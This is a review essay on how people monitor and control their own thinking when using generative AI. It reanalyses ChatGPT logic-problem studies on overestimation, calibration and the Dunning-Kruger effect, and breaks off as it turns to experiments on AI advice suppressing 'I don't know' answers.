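# Metacognitive monitoring and control in people's use of generative AI, and why users often miss their own reliance

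## Monitoring, control and how they are measured

Metacognition is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking. Monitoring means judging the state of that thinking, for example how likely an answer is to be right. Control means acting on that judgement by continuing, checking, asking for help, answering or stopping. Psychologists have studied both since the 1960s, mostly in people who learn word lists or answer quiz questions alone. People who use generative AI, software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request, must also judge material that came from a machine. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how well users can tell how they are performing, how sure they should be, what the AI contributed and whether it has changed their judgement.

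Three claims about AI use need separate evidence: that people rely on AI, that they rely on it too much, and that they do not know they are doing so. Discussions often conflate them, but a person can rely on a chatbot heavily, sensibly and with full awareness. Telling the claims apart takes some concepts from the psychology of memory and a little statistics.

### A model with two levels

Most later work builds on the model that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out in *Metamemory* (1990). They divided thinking into an object level, where a person reads, remembers or solves problems, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how that work is going. In monitoring, which they compared to listening through a telephone handset, information from the object level updates the model. In control, which they compared to speaking into the handset, the meta-level starts, continues or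 ends an action. Control by itself brings back no information, so someone who decides to reread a page has to monitor again afterwards to find out how well they understand it.

Nelson and Narens's standard example is a student preparing for an exam, who sets a target level of mastery, studies an item, judges how well they know it, and either continues or moves on. In one experiment, Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure of getting everything right on a later test, but the students recalled 49%. One explanation is faulty monitoring. An item just read is still in short-term memory, so it seems better learned than it is, and Nelson and Narens had early results in which predictions became more accurate after a short delay. But the students may also have known that they were not ready and stopped anyway, and Nelson and Narens called for more research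 on motivation. Similarly, a user who leaves a chatbot's answer unchecked may feel sure of it, or may have doubts and not bother to check.

Nelson and Narens studied people's reports about their own minds without assuming the reports were accurate. They compared themselves to optics specialists who study a telescope to learn both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. On this view, even a mistaken feeling of knowing matters, because people act on it.

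In 1979 the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who coined the word "metacognition", also distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge consists of lasting beliefs about people ("I am bad at dates"), tasks ("a long contract is hard to summarise") and strategies ("testing myself works better than rereading"). Metacognitive experiences are feelings that arise during a task, such as ease, confidence or doubt. A user's belief that chatbots can be wrong is metacognitive knowledge, while the feeling, on reading a particular reply, that it makes perfect sense is a metacognitive experience.

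People's feelings can conflict with their knowledge, and they do not always follow the knowledge. Asher Koriat reviews the evidence in a chapter of *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, edited by Keren and Wu (2015). In one of his own experiments, people studying word pairs predicted about the same recall whether they expected the test at once, after a week or after a year. Presumably they all believed that memories fade, but this belief affected their predictions only when the experimenters asked how many words they would forget instead of how many they would remember. In *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) describes people who could not correct a feeling even though they had the relevant knowledge. An anagram seemed easy to them only because they already knew its solution, and they stopped allowing for this when they had to divide their attention. If chatbot users resemble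 these participants, a general warning that AI makes mistakes may do little to reduce their confidence in the answer on the screen.

### Inferring how well one is doing

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart proposed that people can inspect their memory directly and detect whether an answer is stored there. Most researchers now think people infer what they know from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how familiar a question looks. Evidence for this view comes from one of Koriat's experiments, in which people felt surer of remembering a studied string of letters later the more letters they could report. Wrong letters raised their confidence as much as right ones, which would not have happened if they had direct access to the stored string.

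Such cues are usually reliable because what comes to mind is more often right than wrong, but they fail when this isn't so. For example, many people asked for the capital of Australia think of information that points to the wrong city. On questions like this, among people who could not recall the answer, those with a stronger feeling of knowing it were worse at recognizing it afterwards. Koriat's chapter describes other failures. In one experiment, people expected to do well at recalling answers they had retrieved quickly, but they later recalled these less than the answers they had retrieved slowly. In another, a word's font size affected people's predictions of recall but not recall itself. People also overestimate what they will remember if they can see the answer when they make the prediction, as people reading a chatbot's explanation can.

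People also use effort as a cue when they judge their own learning. Koriat and his colleagues let learners study each item for as long as they liked, and found that the longer an item took, the less the learners expected to remember it. But when some items were worth more points, the learners spent longer on those and expected to remember them better. Extra study time therefore lowered learners' confidence when the item seemed to need it, but raised their confidence when they had chosen to work harder. Someone who has a chatbot draft or solve something puts in little of this effort, so they have less of this evidence about how hard the problem was.

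The accuracy of self-judgement therefore depends on how heavily people rely on a cue and how well it predicts success in that setting. Generative AI can make people's self-judgements less accurate by changing how well the cues predict success, even if people rely on them as before. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, suggested that the speed and ease with which these systems produce long, fluent text may raise users' confidence in both the text and their own ability to evaluate it. They argued by analogy from research on memory and web search, and noted that nobody had yet measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI in this way. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, extend the conjecture to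 long-term use, where small, unnoticed changes in beliefs and habits might add up to what they call drift.

### From prompt to decision

Suppose someone has a burning feeling above the stomach after meals and asks a chatbot about it. They have to work out what they want to know, put the sensation into words, read the reply, decide whether it answers the question and whether to believe it, perhaps rephrase and try again, and then decide whether to see a doctor. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare this person to a manager delegating work to a team. They group the monitoring and control involved into three metacognitive demands: framing the request, judging the output, and deciding what to delegate. These demands are only part of the mental effort. They include working out what a prompt should ask for, but not the tiring work of typing a long one.

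Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) looked at how this goes in practice in a small interview-style study of health questions, *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents for Health*. They built a plain chat interface on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and gave each of 15 people, aged 21 to 78, two invented scenarios from a set of six they had written with a physician. The participants talked through their thinking as they used the interface.

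Nine of the 15 participants had trouble knowing how to begin their request or what details to give, and eleven struggled to describe bodily sensations in a way the chatbot would interpret correctly. To make up for not having a doctor to question them, four participants recalled what doctors usually ask (when it started, how often, how bad) and used that as a checklist, while six typed every symptom they could think of into one long message.

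When a reply missed the point, participants could not easily tell why. The wording might have been vague, the model might have been poor at the task, or the same prompt might have worked better on another try, since these systems' output varies. Eight participants kept rewording a symptom until they felt sure the model had understood it. Five said they kept trying without making progress, unsure whether to adjust the wording again or change their approach altogether. This is a problem of control as much as of monitoring.

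To judge the output, a user needs a realistic sense of their own ability to evaluate it. Six participants used the opening lines as a cue, and felt more confident in the rest of the reply if those lines restated their question correctly. A correct restatement is reasonable evidence that the reply concerns the right problem, but weak evidence that its medical content is correct. Others coped with the length of the replies by reading only the bold headings (five people) or skipping to the closing summary (four). A possible reason is that the longer people work on a problem, the less confidence they require before they settle for an answer, according to research on reasoning that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite. Five participants compared the replies with familiar medical sites such as the Mayo Clinic's, which was the only one of these strategies that used evidence from outside the conversation.

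Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an external aid, such as a calendar or a chatbot. Earlier experiments link people's decisions about what to offload to their self-confidence. People who doubt their memory set more reminders, even after researchers account for how good their memory is. In a study of chess players with an AI adviser, the players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on its advice, but their confidence in the AI did not. People who misjudge their own ability will therefore tend to delegate the wrong tasks, whatever they think of the AI.

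In the health study, many participants set limits. Seven treated the causes that the chatbot listed as ideas to look into, and four made a rule to stop at a certain point, such as the first mention of medication or tests. Participants found it harder to keep to a plan. Eight let the chatbot's follow-up questions steer the conversation. One of them had meant to ask about treatment, but got a question about lifestyle and "just followed that instead".

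These counts describe the demands as participants experienced them. They don't show how common each demand is among chatbot users, since the sample was small and the researchers chose it for variety. The scenarios were fictional, and having to explain every step to an interviewer may well have made people more reflective than they are at home. Ramesh and colleagues also sorted the responses into the stages that Tankelevitch's group had proposed, so the good fit is not an independent test of the framework. They did not score participants' decisions as right or wrong, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much. Participants averaged 16 out of 19 on a questionnaire about their metacognitive habits, but those scores did not reflect the difficulties they then described, which suggests that asking people how carefully they generally think is a poor substitute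 for observing them at a task.

### Overestimation, calibration and sensitivity

Measuring how accurately people judge their own performance requires a task with known right answers. The simplest method is to ask them afterwards how many they got right. Overestimation is their estimated score minus their actual score, so someone who estimates four out of five but got three has overestimated by one. A fuller method is to ask for their confidence after every answer, usually as a percentage.

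For example, a person might answer five questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Three answers are right, with ratings of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two are wrong, with ratings of 85% and 50%. The person's mean confidence is 73%, and their accuracy is 60%.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Here confidence exceeds accuracy by 13 percentage points, so the person is overconfident. A stricter version looks at each level of confidence separately, since answers rated 80% should turn out right 80% of the time. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the formula

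C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − cⱼ)²

where N is the number of answers, Nⱼ the number that received confidence level j, fⱼ that level expressed as a probability, and cⱼ the share of those answers that were right. Perfect calibration gives zero. The formula needs many answers at each level, so it would mean little for the five above.

Metacognitive sensitivity, a separate property, is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if a person's three right answers are rated 90, 80 and 60 and their two wrong answers 85 and 50, there are six pairs to compare. The right answer rated 90 is above both wrong answers, while those rated 80 and 60 are each above only the one rated 50. The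 right answer therefore has the higher rating in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation.

A researcher draws the curve in the name by moving a cut-off down the confidence scale and, at each cut-off, plotting the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. At a cut-off of 80, these shares are two of the three right answers and one of the two wrong ones. The area under the curve is again 0.67.

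A person can be well calibrated but have no sensitivity, or the reverse, as a comparison of three people with the same 60% accuracy shows. The last row adapts an example from Fleming and Lau. Ties count as half a win.

| Person | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90, 80, 60 | 85, 50 | 73% | 0.67 |
| Same rating throughout | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60% | 0.5 |
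| Overconfident but discerning | 90, 90, 90 | 80, 80 | 86% | 1 |

The person who rates everything at 60 is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to check. The person in the last row is 26 points overconfident, yet could find both errors by rechecking the answers with the lower rating. Calibration helps someone using AI decide how much to check overall, and sensitivity helps them decide which answers to check. From an estimate of the total score alone, a researcher cannot tell whether a person who overestimates is merely rating themselves generously or cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones.

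The AUC also has weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing data sets from two-choice tasks. The AUC rose steeply as tasks became easier, and it also rose when Rahnev recoded the same people's ratings to make them look more confident. Help from a chatbot often makes a task easier, so a difference in AUC between people with and without that help need not reflect a difference in self-insight. Rahnev also compared scores from one half of each person's answers with scores from the other half. The average correlation across the measures was only 0.42 with 50 answers per person, but 0.86 with 100. An experiment with 20 questions can therefore compare groups but can hardly rank individuals.

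Fleming and Lau recommend correcting for difficulty with a measure they call metacognitive efficiency. It is the ratio of the information in a person's confidence ratings to the information their answers show they had. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of that information is missing from the ratings. Rahnev found that ratios of this kind remove most of the effect of difficulty but overcorrect slightly.

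### Reliance, overreliance and unawareness

Reliance is the use of an AI's output in one's work or judgement. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its paragraph to meet a deadline. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) cite annual surveys in which the share of British undergraduates who use AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026. They argue that when nearly everybody uses AI, the useful question is how they use it.

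To establish that people rely on AI, researchers need a record of their behaviour. They can log what people copy, count how often they change an answer after seeing the AI's, or compare their work with that of people who had no AI. Reliance is not necessarily a mistake. If a chatbot is better than the user at listing the possible causes of a symptom, it makes sense for the user to take its list. Even when the user could do as well alone, the time saved may be worth an occasional harmless error. Refusing help can also be a mistake. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study of logical reasoning in which poor performers overrated themselves and so made too little use of an AI's advice.

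Overreliance means accepting AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. To show it, a researcher needs a record of the person's AI use, and also needs to know which outputs were wrong and what the person would have concluded without them or after checking them. Decision tasks with known answers provide this benchmark. If people answer a question correctly alone and then switch to the AI's wrong answer, that switch is an error of reliance. Whether they relied too much overall also depends on how often they switched from wrong to right. Essays and other open-ended work rarely allow such scoring because, as Hossain and Nawmi point out, there is no signal of correctness for judging whether reliance is excessive.

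To show that people are unaware of their reliance, researchers must compare what the AI contributed with what people believe it contributed. Showing that people misjudge their scores is not enough. The person with the stomach complaint might know that the whole explanation came from the chatbot and be wrong only about how good it was. Conversely, someone might absorb a sound suggestion, come to think of it as their own, and be no worse off. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of the AI's influence, such as a comparison group, and must ask people about that same influence in a way that lets them admit it.

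This difficulty affects questionnaires about reliance. Hossain and Nawmi developed one with 382 American undergraduates that distinguishes, among other patterns, students who plan and evaluate their use of AI from students who have it do all the writing. It can detect patterns that students recognise in themselves and are willing to admit. A student who has stopped noticing how much the AI writes will not report it, so identifying that student requires a second source, such as a log of the drafts.

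## Logic problems with ChatGPT: how well people estimate their scores

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimated and actual scores in two studies of logic problems solved with ChatGPT. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. The published abstract has the same sample sizes and main results as the preprint but words the aim more cautiously, as finding out how AI use "is associated with" people's monitoring.

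The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is a causal claim. For it to be true, people using ChatGPT would have to overestimate their scores more than similar people without it, but they didn't in the one study that included both groups.

### ChatGPT users and an older sample

In Study 1, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They worked with GPT-4o in a chat window and had to prompt it at least once before deciding on an answer. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

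Study 1 had no unaided group, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without help in an earlier experiment, reported in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). The ChatGPT users averaged 12.98 correct answers, and the unaided sample averaged 9.45. ChatGPT by itself averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

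On average, the ChatGPT users thought they had got 16.50 problems right, an overestimate of 3.5 points, which the paper rounds to four. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The mean AUC was 0.62, and 36 of the 246 people had an AUC no better than the chance level of 0.5.

Most participants relied heavily on ChatGPT. When Fernandes and colleagues asked how they had used it, 145 of the 246 described what the researchers classed as a high level of trust, such as pasting in the question and taking the reply. According to Aalto University's press release, most users rarely prompted more than once per question. The preprint, however, reports 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers, or about 2.4 per answer, so either a minority sent many prompts or people often pasted one question in several pieces.

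This reliance was not clearly excessive. Someone who accepted every answer from ChatGPT would have scored about 0.7 points more than the average participant, and the 145 trusting participants averaged 13.0, the same as the full sample. Some of them surely accepted wrong answers they could have corrected, but the study did not record what each person would have answered alone.

On average, participants knew that ChatGPT had raised their scores, but they overestimated by how much. They estimated that they had scored 16.5 points on average and would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, a difference of 4.9. The actual difference between the aided and unaided samples was 3.5 points.

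Their estimates may have come largely from their opinion of ChatGPT. Before the test they predicted a score of 16.0, so working through 20 problems changed their average estimate by only half a point. After the test they thought ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.7, about four points too high. The answers to that question vary too much for a 20-point scale, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers, but the groups without this problem averaged 17.7 and 18.0. In Flavell's terms, participants may have relied more on metacognitive knowledge, here a general belief about how good the tool is, than on any experience of doubt or confidence during the task.

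### A comparison group recruited at the same time

The older sample was a weak basis for judging how AI affects self-assessment, because Jansen and colleagues had recruited those people years earlier and asked them a slightly different question, without the words "Using the AI". It was also possible that the ChatGPT users could judge their scores well but had no reason to try.

Study 2 dealt with both issues. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people in the United States and had half solve the 20 problems with ChatGPT and half without. They promised both groups a bonus of 50 pence for an estimate close to the true score, but paid it to everyone.

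| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Mean score (of 20) | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Mean estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Mean confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| Mean AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, and their estimates were 3.5 points higher, so overestimation was almost the same in the two groups. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.8 points on the difference in overestimation. ChatGPT could therefore have raised or lowered overestimation a little, but probably by less than a point.

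Judging by their ratings of single answers, ChatGPT users were, if anything, less overconfident than unaided people, contrary to the headlines. With ChatGPT, average confidence was roughly 85% and accuracy was 67%, so people were overconfident by about 18 percentage points. Without it, average confidence was roughly 75% and accuracy was 49%, a gap of about 27 points. These averages weight the confidence figures for right and wrong answers by the share of each.

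In Study 2, people monitored themselves poorly on these problems with ChatGPT, and about as poorly without it. Fernandes and colleagues note that overestimation was slightly larger without AI, yet their discussion calls the results evidence of "diminished metacognitive monitoring", which implies that monitoring was worse with AI. A later experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), likewise found no significant difference between AI and no-AI groups in score estimates or AUC, although its participants tended to underestimate their scores.

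The even result is not conclusive. ChatGPT made the problems easier, which tends to raise AUC, so the ChatGPT group may have had slightly worse self-insight despite the equal AUCs. ChatGPT users also had less room to overestimate their scores, because they averaged 6.7 points below the maximum, compared with 10.3 for unaided people.

The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to AI. The researchers excluded 48 people, mostly for finishing too quickly, and 43 of them came from the unaided group. These exclusions made the unaided group look better at self-assessment than it was if people who rush also misjudge their scores, or worse if they rush because they know they are guessing.

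### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its rival explanations

Two groups can overestimate their scores by the same amount on average and still differ in which of their members overestimate. Fernandes and colleagues were particularly interested in the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported it in 1999, after testing Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logical reasoning. According to the summary in *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*, students in the bottom quarter on the logic test put their own results at the 62nd percentile, but they were on average at the 12th, so about 88% of the others did better.

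Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that solving a problem takes much the same skill as judging whether a solution is right. People who lack that skill make more mistakes and notice fewer of them. On this view, low scorers have a specific failure of monitoring.

Critics have offered explanations that don't depend on such a failure. Krueger and Mueller pointed out that estimated and actual scores correlate only weakly, so low and high scorers will differ less in their estimates than in their actual scores. If people also tend to think they are better than average, low scorers will greatly overestimate their scores and high scorers will be nearly right.

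The limits of the scale can also contribute. A student who usually gets 97 out of 100 can hardly guess too high but can easily guess too low, and the reverse holds near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, had 665 economics students in Moscow predict their grades in a statistics exam. They fitted a model in which every student's prediction was their true grade plus random error, kept within the limits of the scale. The model produced the Dunning–Kruger pattern even though they had assumed that weak students judged themselves no worse than strong ones did.

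Jansen and colleagues also considered whether people sensibly combine what they noticed during the test with what they expected beforehand. They simulated people who solved ten problems and knew exactly which answers were right. Because everyone started with the same moderate expectation of their ability, the low scorers still overestimated their scores and the high scorers slightly underestimated theirs. Raising the starting expectation lifted everyone's estimates. When the simulated people were worse at recognising right answers, their estimates depended less on their actual scores.

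To decide between the explanations, Jansen and colleagues tested about 4,000 people on grammar and another 4,000 or so on logical reasoning. Their model fitted the data better when they assumed that low scorers were worse at recognising whether an answer was right than when they assumed that everyone was equally good at it. This supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation for people working alone, though the statistical objections still apply to any study that only compares the top and bottom quarters of scorers.

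ChatGPT could change this pattern because the results people get with it depend only partly on their own skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's because the system supplies part of the competence. The novice may then score well without getting any better at judging whether an answer is right.

### A model with bias and noise

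Fernandes and colleagues tested for the effect with a statistical model that has one equation for a person's actual score and another for their estimate:

actual score ~ Binomial(20, Φ(θ))

estimated score ~ Binomial(20, Φ((θ + b)/σ))

Here θ is the person's underlying skill at the task, including any help they have. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts θ into the probability of getting a problem right. A θ of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a θ of 1 gives 84%. The first equation treats the test as 20 independent problems, each with that probability of being answered correctly.

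The estimate depends on the same skill, with two changes. The first adds a bias b to everyone's skill, so a positive b makes people overestimate. The second divides by σ, which the researchers call metacognitive noise and describe as a lack of information about one's own skill. Each group has a single σ, and a value above 1 pulls the estimates of weak and strong solvers towards each other. By the researchers' definition, a group shows the Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

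The median values in Study 2 were b = 0.63 and σ = 1.13 with ChatGPT, and b = 0.75 and σ = 1.53 without AI. Suppose a weak solver can expect to get 8 of the 20 problems right (θ = −0.253) and a strong solver 16 (θ = 0.842). For the weak solver with ChatGPT, (−0.253 + 0.63)/1.13 = 0.33, which Φ converts to a probability of 0.63, or an estimated score of 12.6 out of 20. The same steps give the other three estimates.

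| | Expected score | Estimate with ChatGPT | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 8 | 12.6 (4.6 too high) | 12.5 (4.5 too high) |
| Strong solver | 16 | 18.1 (2.1 too high) | 17.0 (1.0 too high) |

The weak solver overestimates by nearly the same amount with or without ChatGPT, but the strong solver's estimate is about a point further off with ChatGPT. If the model is right, the difference in self-assessment accuracy between weak and strong performers shrank because strong performers judged themselves less accurately, and weak performers gained no insight.

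The model also helps correct for the ChatGPT users having less room to overestimate. It treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more", so people who would have guessed higher do not lower the estimated bias. Even with this correction, b did not clearly differ between the groups, and the probability that it was larger with ChatGPT was only 18%.

In Study 1, the bias (b) had seemed to double with AI, at 0.45 for the ChatGPT users and 0.23 for Jansen's unaided sample. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the change between the studies to the smaller sample in Study 2, which makes its estimates less precise. But the two unaided groups differ too much for that to be the explanation. The plausible range for b was 0.21 to 0.25 in Jansen's sample and 0.58 to 0.95 in the unaided group of Study 2. The people, the bonus or the procedure must have differed, so the doubling in Study 1 is poor evidence that AI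 affects the bias.

### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear?

According to the preprint's abstract, the effect "ceased to exist with AI". This claim is based on σ, which was 1.01 for ChatGPT users in Study 1 and 1.13 in Study 2. The researchers could not distinguish either value from 1 by their chosen threshold, whereas σ was clearly above 1 in both unaided groups.

In Study 2, the plausible range for σ with ChatGPT was 0.93 to 1.36, with about 90% of the probability above 1. Because the range includes 1, the study could not rule out that σ equals 1, but this does not show that it does. The range without AI was 1.18 to 1.96, which overlaps with the range for ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably reduced σ, but the study could not measure precisely by how much.

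The simpler comparison of low and high scorers still shows the old pattern, but more weakly. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In Study 2, the lowest-scoring group again overestimated significantly more than the highest-scoring group with ChatGPT. The gap was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 without AI. Fernandes and colleagues set this comparison aside because a bias shared by everyone could produce such a gap. In the worked example, if σ were exactly 1 and b stayed at 0.63, the weak solver would still overestimate by 4.9 points and the strong one by 2.6, since a strong solver's estimate has less room to rise.

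Whether the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished with ChatGPT depends partly on how it is defined. The worst performers still overestimated their scores the most, which is what people usually mean by the effect. Kruger and Dunning meant that the worst performers have a special difficulty in judging themselves, and the evidence for that became too weak to detect when people used ChatGPT.

ChatGPT also made that difficulty harder to detect by narrowing the differences between people's scores. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Dividing participants into quarters by score therefore produced very uneven groups. The lowest group had 110 people, while the 22 people in the highest group all scored 16. In Study 2, the standard deviation of scores was 2.4 with ChatGPT and 3.6 without it.

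Within this narrower range, people's estimates followed their scores at least as well as they did without AI. The correlation between estimates and scores was 0.34 with ChatGPT and 0.25 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the spread of scores and estimates, these correlations imply that a person who scored one point higher gave an estimate about 0.4 points higher with ChatGPT and about 0.3 points higher without. If people at every skill level had overestimated by the same amount, both increases would have been one point.

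A low score without AI suggests that a person is bad at this kind of problem, but when everyone has ChatGPT, it may instead mean that they overruled good answers or left part of the question out of the prompt. To find out whether unskilled people are still unaware of their errors when they have AI, researchers would have to measure each person's logical skill without AI and then see how well they judge their aided score. Study 2 cannot answer this because it measured aided and unaided performance in different people. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that AI made participants equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing.

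### People who say they understand AI

Both studies also asked the ChatGPT users to rate their own knowledge of AI, including technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who rated their technical understanding higher did not score any better on the problems, but they overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2.

A correlation of 0.2 is small, accounting for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. On the 20-problem test, someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average would typically overestimate their score by 0.7 or 0.8 of a problem more than someone with an average rating. The other two parts of the questionnaire correlated more weakly with overestimation, and only the correlation for critical appraisal in Study 2 (0.14) was statistically significant. People who rated their technical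 understanding highly also had somewhat lower AUCs in Study 2, but this link was not statistically significant in Study 1.

In both studies, people who did better on the test overestimated their scores less. Aalto University's press release nevertheless calls the result a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, as does Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. In a true reversal, better performers would overestimate more. People who thought they knew more about AI did overestimate more, but this self-rated knowledge had no measurable connection with their test performance. The headline of Live Science's *The more that people use AI* departs further from the data by linking overestimation to how much people use AI. The questionnaire asked what people knew and could do, not how often they used AI.

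It is also unclear whether the link is specific to AI. Fernandes and colleagues point out that people who know little may overrate their knowledge, whether of AI or of anything else. Someone who rates themselves too highly on a questionnaire may well overestimate their test score too. If people who claimed technical understanding overestimated their scores just as much without ChatGPT, a general habit of rating oneself highly would explain the result. The researchers did not collect these ratings from the unaided group, so that explanation remains open.

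Another explanation consistent with the data is that people who know how language models work may think more highly of the models' abilities, and so expect more right answers from them. If so, a course on the technology could make self-assessment worse unless it also taught people how often a model fails on the kind of problem they are working on. The correlations cannot distinguish this explanation from people simply rating themselves generously, but they do not support the hope that technical knowledge alone makes people better judges of their work with AI.

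### Why a diagnostic task gave a different result

In a different experiment, reported in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026), participants made diagnostic decisions with varying levels of AI support for their memory and judgement. Here, confidence did match accuracy most closely among people who had no support. Those who offloaded judgement became overconfident, and those who offloaded both memory and judgement became underconfident.

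This conflicts with Study 2. The difference between estimating a total and rating single answers does not explain the conflict, because the unaided people in Study 2 were also the more overconfident group when they rated single answers.

Both results could be right, because help can change people's confidence and accuracy by different amounts. Overconfidence grows when confidence rises more than accuracy, and shrinks when it rises less. On the LSAT problems, the two rose by almost the same amount (3.5 and 3.6 points), so people stayed about as overconfident as they would have been without help. In the diagnostic task, support for judgement must have raised confidence relative to accuracy, and support for both memory and judgement must have lowered it.

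This may be partly because people were already far too confident on the LSAT problems without ChatGPT, so there was little good calibration to disturb. If people judge their own performance on a diagnostic task fairly well unaided, almost any unequal change in confidence and accuracy will make the two match less closely.

The cues people have for judging their own answers may also matter. Someone who has to remember the relevant facts but gets help with the conclusion may take a conclusion that fits those facts as confirmation of their own reasoning, while someone who gets help with both has little effort or recall of their own to judge by and may doubt a correct decision. This explanation would fit the research on effort and ease as cues to confidence, but the results alone do not establish it.

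People may also adjust better for help that they notice. Across eight experiments with 2,440 people, *Harder Than You Think*, published in *Psychological Science*, found that people were better calibrated when outside assistance came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. In Study 2, people had to write a prompt and wait for a reply, which made ChatGPT's help easy to notice. This may be why they raised their estimates by about as much as ChatGPT raised their scores, though they did not correct the overconfidence they would have had without it.

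The near match in Study 2 also depended on how good ChatGPT was at these problems. If people estimate their scores mainly from a general opinion of the chatbot, they will give much the same estimate whether it solves 13 of the 20 problems or 19. An estimate of 17 would be too low if the model solved 19. If it solved only 8, people who kept accepting its answers would be much further off than anyone in these studies, unless something in the answers made them doubt it.

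## Film questions with wrong AI answers: when people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reported five experiments on whether people still decline questions they are unsure about when an AI offers them an answer. The researchers asked the 3,132 participants about small details in films, choosing questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, but people who could consult it declined only 6%.

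An AI could lead people to say "I don't know" less often by making them surer that their answer is right, which would be a change in monitoring, or by making them willing to answer when they are less sure, which would be a change in control. An older model of how people report their memories helps distinguish the two.

### Confidence and the criterion for answering

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, modelled how someone who is free to say "I don't know", such as a witness in court, decides whether to answer. The person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a criterion. The criterion depends on the payoff for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

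In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa answered 60 general-knowledge questions, guessing where necessary, and rated how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test for money and could skip questions. Some students gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so answering paid on average if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Others lost ten shekels for a wrong answer, which raised the break-even point to 91%.

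Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's criterion by finding the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those they withheld. The criterion averaged 61% with equal gains and losses and 84% with the heavy penalty, so the students adjusted to the payoffs, though imperfectly. Students who had to produce their own answers got 47% right when they answered every question. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right with equal gains and losses, and 88% with the heavy penalty.

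Skipping questions helps only if people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony". Schubert did, but people may confidently name Mozart or Beethoven. The students still acted on their confidence, and needed about the same level before giving an answer, 68% for ordinary questions and 63% for deceptive ones. But their confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy on the deceptive questions, where only 21% of the answers they chose to give were right, compared with 75% on the ordinary ones.

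### Six questions about films

Marcoccia and colleagues asked every participant the same six questions, including what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make them up.

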